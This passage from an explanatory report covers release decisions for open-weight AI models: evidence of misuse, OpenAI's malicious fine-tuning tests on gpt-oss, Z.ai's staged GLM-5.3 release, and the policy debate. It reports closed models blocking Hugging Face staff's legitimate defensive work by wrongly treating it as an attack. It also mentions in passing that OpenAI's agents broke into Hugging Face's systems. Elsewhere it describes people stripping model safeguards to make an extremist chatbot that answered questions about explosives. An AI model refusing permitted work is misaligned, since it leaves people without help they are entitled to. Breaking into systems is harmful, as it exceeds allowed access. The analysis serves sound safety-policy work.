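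CBS News reports that the organisation found no evidence of terrorists or extremist groups using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* describes a self-identified Nazi who removed a model's safeguards and sold it as a chatbot for $14.88, a number significant to neo-Nazis. The chatbot answered questions about explosives and biological toxins. LBC's headline, that extremists are stripping chatbots of their safety controls to help plan attacks, goes well beyond the discovery of one product for sale.

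Counter Extremism Project's *The risks of "uncensored" AI in the hands of terrorists* (2026) describes another possible case, in which a user in a pro-ISIS chat group allegedly asked an "uncensored AI" for technical information about explosives. If the allegation is true, it is evidence of interest, but the user would still have had to do much more to carry out an attack.

Broekaret and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute think tank, argue for a sober view of the Islamic State's use of AI, based on how jihadist groups have adopted other technologies. They still name open-source models as one of two issues counterterrorism agencies shouldn't overlook.

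Misuse outside terrorism is much better documented. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite research that identified open-weight models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. These cases and the criminal services built on uncensored models show that people modify open weights to cause harm.

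But most of this misuse depends on a model's willingness to comply, or on its ability to make realistic images, rather than on expert knowledge of weapons. It is a good reason to test models with their refusals removed, but it provides very little evidence about whether anyone has privately done the expensive biology or hacking training that OpenAI simulated.

### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

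The kinds of misuse that investigators have confirmed tend to leave evidence. Abuse images circulate, and someone selling a chatbot has to reach customers. A person who plans an attack with a downloaded model may leave nothing the developer can see. Tse and colleagues point out that developers can't trace misuse of open weights back to its source, so even after an attack they might not learn that their model was used.

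If extremists made serious use of modified models 20 times in a year, and investigators had a 5% chance of confirming each case, there would be a 36% chance that they confirmed none. If they had a 50% chance of confirming each case, the chance that they confirmed none would be about one in a million. A lack of reports could therefore be strong evidence against this much misuse or almost no evidence, depending on the detection rate, which nobody knows.

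People would notice a successful mass-casualty attack, so the absence of one is easier to interpret. But such attacks are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence about whether the risk has changed. If a type of attack happened once every 20 years on average, about 95% of years would pass without one. If open-weight models doubled that rate, about 90% of years would still pass without one.

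With better monitoring, a lack of reported abuse would be stronger evidence that abuse is rare. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of comparable closed models, whose developers can see the requests, and tracking modified models on public sites. Casper and colleagues describe methods for identifying which earlier model a model came from by examining its weights. Investigators could use these methods on a model found on a seized computer, but they need a copy of the weights first. Abuse of closed models is easier to observe, but the people most worried about getting caught are the most likely to avoid those models.

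## How do the results enter decisions to release weights?

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to High capability in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI answered no to both questions and published the weights. Much of the evidence came from the worst-case tests, but someone still had to decide what score would be too high for release.

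### What OpenAI left to judgement

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model was below High. OpenAI answers in its own name whether the model is a significant advance over other open-weight models, so it is unclear whether the group ruled on that too. In one place the company writes that "the answer is no", and in another that a significant advance is "unlikely". The weaker wording fits the evidence better, since gpt-oss clearly led every open-weight rival on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI never said how large a lead it would have considered significant.

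It also didn't say what it would have done if the two answers had differed.

| Could fine-tuning reach High? | Would release advance open models in biology? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | OpenAI released gpt-oss |
| No | Yes | OpenAI stated no rule |
| Yes | No | The framework demands safeguards that a downloaded copy can't keep, so release would need an argument from marginal risk |
| Yes | Yes | OpenAI would presumably keep the weights private |

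The case in the second row could easily arise, because a model can be well short of High and still be the best one attackers can download. OpenAI asked the comparison question only about biology, where gpt-oss was strongest, so it would not have considered an advance in hacking that fell short of High.

METR had criticised the lack of published criteria for High, but the model card does give one indicative threshold that OpenAI used, the 80th-percentile expert's score on TroubleshootingBench. The fine-tuned model scored more than ten points below it. Readers still don't know how the group weighed this result against the two tests where the model beat the expert baselines.

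An outside reviewer had also urged OpenAI to score open and closed models together, apparently so that one could fill in where the other refused. OpenAI declined because closed models rarely refuse its harmless stand-in questions, so the result would be of little use in predicting performance on real malicious tasks. That is a fair objection to the questions, but OpenAI did not measure the danger of combining models.

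### Rules other developers have written

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when to release weights, so one company could consider a model too dangerous to publish while another published its equivalent after minimal testing. They point out that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, which didn't commit Meta to publishing one. They want developers to release a model's weights only when they have credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks.

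Tse and colleagues, the group from Concordia AI and Z.ai, turn a similar idea into three zones:

- Green: the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the model as released and for versions that people later modify, including maliciously fine-tuned ones. The developer can publish the weights with documentation and some monitoring.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take precautions. The developer can release the model in stages, limit it to vetted researchers or particular uses, or offer it through an API while it evaluates a release of the weights.
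- Red: the model crosses a "red line" in a field such as biology or hacking. The developer suspends or postpones the release. If a model turns out to be red after release, nobody can take it back, and the response has to come from everyone else.

The green zone is the rule that most clearly requires a fine-tuned worst-case test, because a developer can hardly judge maliciously fine-tuned versions of a model without making one. Tse and colleagues call such a test "a necessary step" for open-weight release. OpenAI says that a rigorous assessment should include fine-tuning, but its model card doesn't present this as a condition for every future release.

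This may leave a loophole, though. Tse and colleagues say that models well below the closed frontier need only lighter measures, such as "simplified evaluation", and don't specify whether that includes fine-tuning. But a model well below the frontier can still be dangerous. If closed models passed a danger threshold a year ago, an open-weight model six months behind them has probably passed it too.

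### Why the threshold might be lower for open weights

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one, because monitoring and account bans reduce the risk from a closed model.

They don't say how much lower the threshold should be, and an assessor can easily count the same danger twice. Suppose a closed model becomes unacceptable at a score of 60 on some test, and malicious fine-tuning adds 8 points. An open-weight model that scores 52 as released can then reach 60, so the limit for the unmodified model should be 52. An assessor who has already fine-tuned the model should compare the result with 60, because the limit of 52 already allows for the effect of fine-tuning.

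A stricter limit on the fine-tuned score can still make sense. If the closed model's limit of 60 assumes that monitoring will catch some abuse, the equivalent limit without monitoring might be 55 after fine-tuning, or 47 for the model as released. A developer can measure the 8-point difference between those two limits by fine-tuning the model. The 5-point reduction from 60 depends on how well monitoring works, which the developer would have to estimate from its experience with closed models.

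The limit can also change over time. Tse and colleagues set it relative to a society's ability to withstand harm, which improves if, for example, companies that make DNA check every order for dangerous sequences. A model that is unacceptable one year could therefore become acceptable a few years later, even if its test scores stay the same.

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said that the weights would follow in two weeks. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that the release would come after additional safety evaluation. Until then, according to SemiAnalysis, people could use the model through Z.ai's API, its coding subscription and its programming software. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai limited the most sensitive exploit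 features to vetted security partners and added safeguards to reject malicious requests. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* dates the release of the weights to 28 August, but the consultancy noze's *GLM-5.3* gives 25 August.

Tse and colleagues cite Z.ai's release as an example of choosing the right release channel. They say vetted partners first tested the model in controlled settings, access then widened, and Z.ai published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

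Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes the coding and hacking benchmarks in detail, including the time limits and the websites the model could reach. But it doesn't include refusal rates, results from the partners' two-week review, or scores for a maliciously fine-tuned version. Z.ai may have tested such a version and kept the results private. The framework that calls this test necessary cites a document from mid-September, so it came out after the weights did, and Z.ai didn't break a published rule of its own. Still, it is odd that a framework Z.ai helped write presents the release as an example for others without mentioning the test.

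Z.ai also announced the release date before the review ended. Partners could still have found something bad enough to change the plan, but outsiders don't know what kind of finding would have done so. Cornelißen concludes that nobody outside the company can judge what the delay achieved.

It probably did little to limit determined attackers, since Anthropic later removed the released model's refusals cheaply. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged at launch that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model.

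### A licence aimed at very large hosts

The licence lets anyone use, modify, fine-tune and sell the model, with one exception. A company that sells access to models as a service must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have together taken in more than $10 billion over twelve consecutive months. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it. According to noze, the clause doesn't apply to companies that build the model into specific product features or only pass requests on to another host.

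Putting conditions on hosts makes some sense, since many attackers would have to rent access to a model this large. But the clause covers only the biggest cloud companies, which probably have the best monitoring already. It exempts small hosts that don't screen their customers and attackers who run their own copy. Criminal services would ignore the licence anyway.

The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash came out under the standard MIT licence, without the clause. By 2 September, people had downloaded it 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 for the large model.

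### Options between release and refusal

A developer with a worrying test result can do several things short of keeping the model to itself, and different results favour different choices.

| Option | Results that favour it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the weights | Scores were still rising when testing stopped, or the model is unusually good at finding flaws that defenders can fix | No help against harms that take years to defend against |
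| Give vetted users access through an API | The fine-tuned model is too dangerous to publish, but defenders could use the same skill | Users can't run or alter the model privately |
| Let vetted users download the weights | As above, and the defenders' work requires private data or changes to the model | One leak makes the weights public |
| Publish a smaller model | The smaller model, after its own fine-tuning, adds little to what people can already download | It may also be less useful |
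| Publish a filtered model | Dangerous scores stay low even after training on material from the field | Users can supply missing facts in the prompt |
| Warn defenders first | The model finds specific flaws in widely used software | Systems that nobody updates stay exposed |

A delay helps only if people use the time. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it also opened a site listing the flaws its models had found, 2,436 of them in 269 projects by eWeek's count. Axios reports that Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for more. This work is useful, but two weeks is a short time to act on it. If maintainers fixed 5% of the remaining flaws every week, they would have fixed about 10% after two weeks and half after three months. Users would then have to install the updates.

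Controlled downloads get riskier with every approved user. If each of 100 organisations has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. With ten organisations, it is just under 10%. API access avoids this problem, so controlled downloads make most sense for a handful of auditors, or for defenders who can't send their data to anyone.

A smaller model needs its own worst-case test if its developer withholds the larger one. GLM-5.3-Flash built a working browser exploit in Anthropic's study, even though it is less than half the size of GLM-5.3. OpenAI fine-tuned only the larger gpt-oss model, which was reasonable because it was releasing both models and the larger one was more dangerous.

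A developer can warn defenders alongside any of the other choices, and doing so takes little effort. But testers need to record which flaws the model found and in what software, because maintainers can't work out what to fix from a benchmark score of 54%.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the more lasting ones at the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Three days after GLM-5.3's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but Brockman's concern is consistent with what Anthropic and government testers later found.

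### The letter of July 2026

By then the question had become political. In July, Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which nearly matched the best American models at a much lower price, and reports followed that some Trump administration officials wanted to restrict open models. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) adds that the year before, the US Commerce Department had considered blocking access to software from Chinese AI developers.

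On 24 July, a group led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. More than 70 companies had signed within days, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. The version hosted by Microsoft (2026) argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and weakens competition. It adds that open weights let many more people look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the companies concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

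Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a few days later that his company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). But he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Amodei wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable open and closed models, limits on chip exports to authoritarian countries, and a crackdown on large-scale copying of models through their outputs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026).

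Both sides have money at stake. The State of AI points out that Nvidia would sell more chips if thousands of companies ran their own models, while companies that sell access to closed models would gain from restrictions on foreign open-weight competitors. Google and OpenAI, which sell such access, did not sign at first but had by 27 July. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* finds Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible, but expects that restrictions could favour large AI companies and wouldn't stop sophisticated attackers.

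The best evidence for the defenders' case comes from Hugging Face. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, its staff first tried to investigate with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. The staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead. A company in the middle of a break-in may not have time to apply for vetted access to closed models.

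This is a good argument for having capable open-weight models available, but a weaker one for releasing each new model, because GLM-5.2 was already public and turned out to be good enough. A defender might need something stronger against attackers using GLM-5.3, but attackers can download GLM-5.3 only because Z.ai released it.

### How much of the dispute can worst-case tests settle?

Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to determine whether open weights help attackers or defenders more. The letter also praises rigorous evaluation and red teaming, but it calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". The two positions are fairly close if a fine-tuned model that builds working exploits in a laboratory counts as a demonstration. But if only actual damage counts, protections will always come too late for the model that caused it, because its weights will already be public.

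Worst-case tests are most useful in the dispute over releasing weights when they find little added capability. If a fine-tuned model adds almost nothing to what people can already download, and the assessors tried hard enough, then release would do little harm and its benefits don't need to be measured precisely. OpenAI made roughly this argument for releasing gpt-oss. The argument covers only one model at a time, and small increases in harm can add up over a series of releases.

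A high result is less decisive than a low one, because defenders can use the same hacking skills as attackers. Suppose attackers carry out 100 successful attacks a year, and a new open-weight model would let them carry out 130 if defenders did nothing in response. Defenders using the same model would have to prevent 30 of the 130, or 23%, to keep the total from rising. A worst-case test can help estimate the increase from 100 to 130, but not whether defenders would prevent 5% of attacks or 50%, which depends on how many of them use the model and how fast they fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

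A high result would be more informative in biology. If Amodei is right that defences take years, defenders could prevent very few attacks in the meantime, whatever model they had. Fine-tuning tests can't check his claim about how fast vaccines can be produced, but they can show whether a model is capable enough for the claim to matter.

Many benefits of releasing weights are unrelated to defence. OpenAI's model card reports that gpt-oss nearly matched o3 on HealthBench, a test built on realistic conversations about health, and suggests that open models could be especially valuable where privacy and cost limit access to care. HealthBench scores are about as indirect a measure of patients' health as ProtocolQA scores are of the ability to build a working weapon. The card includes both kinds of result, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it weighed them. Tse and colleagues expect developers to reach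 different conclusions about the same model, depending on how much risk they will tolerate.
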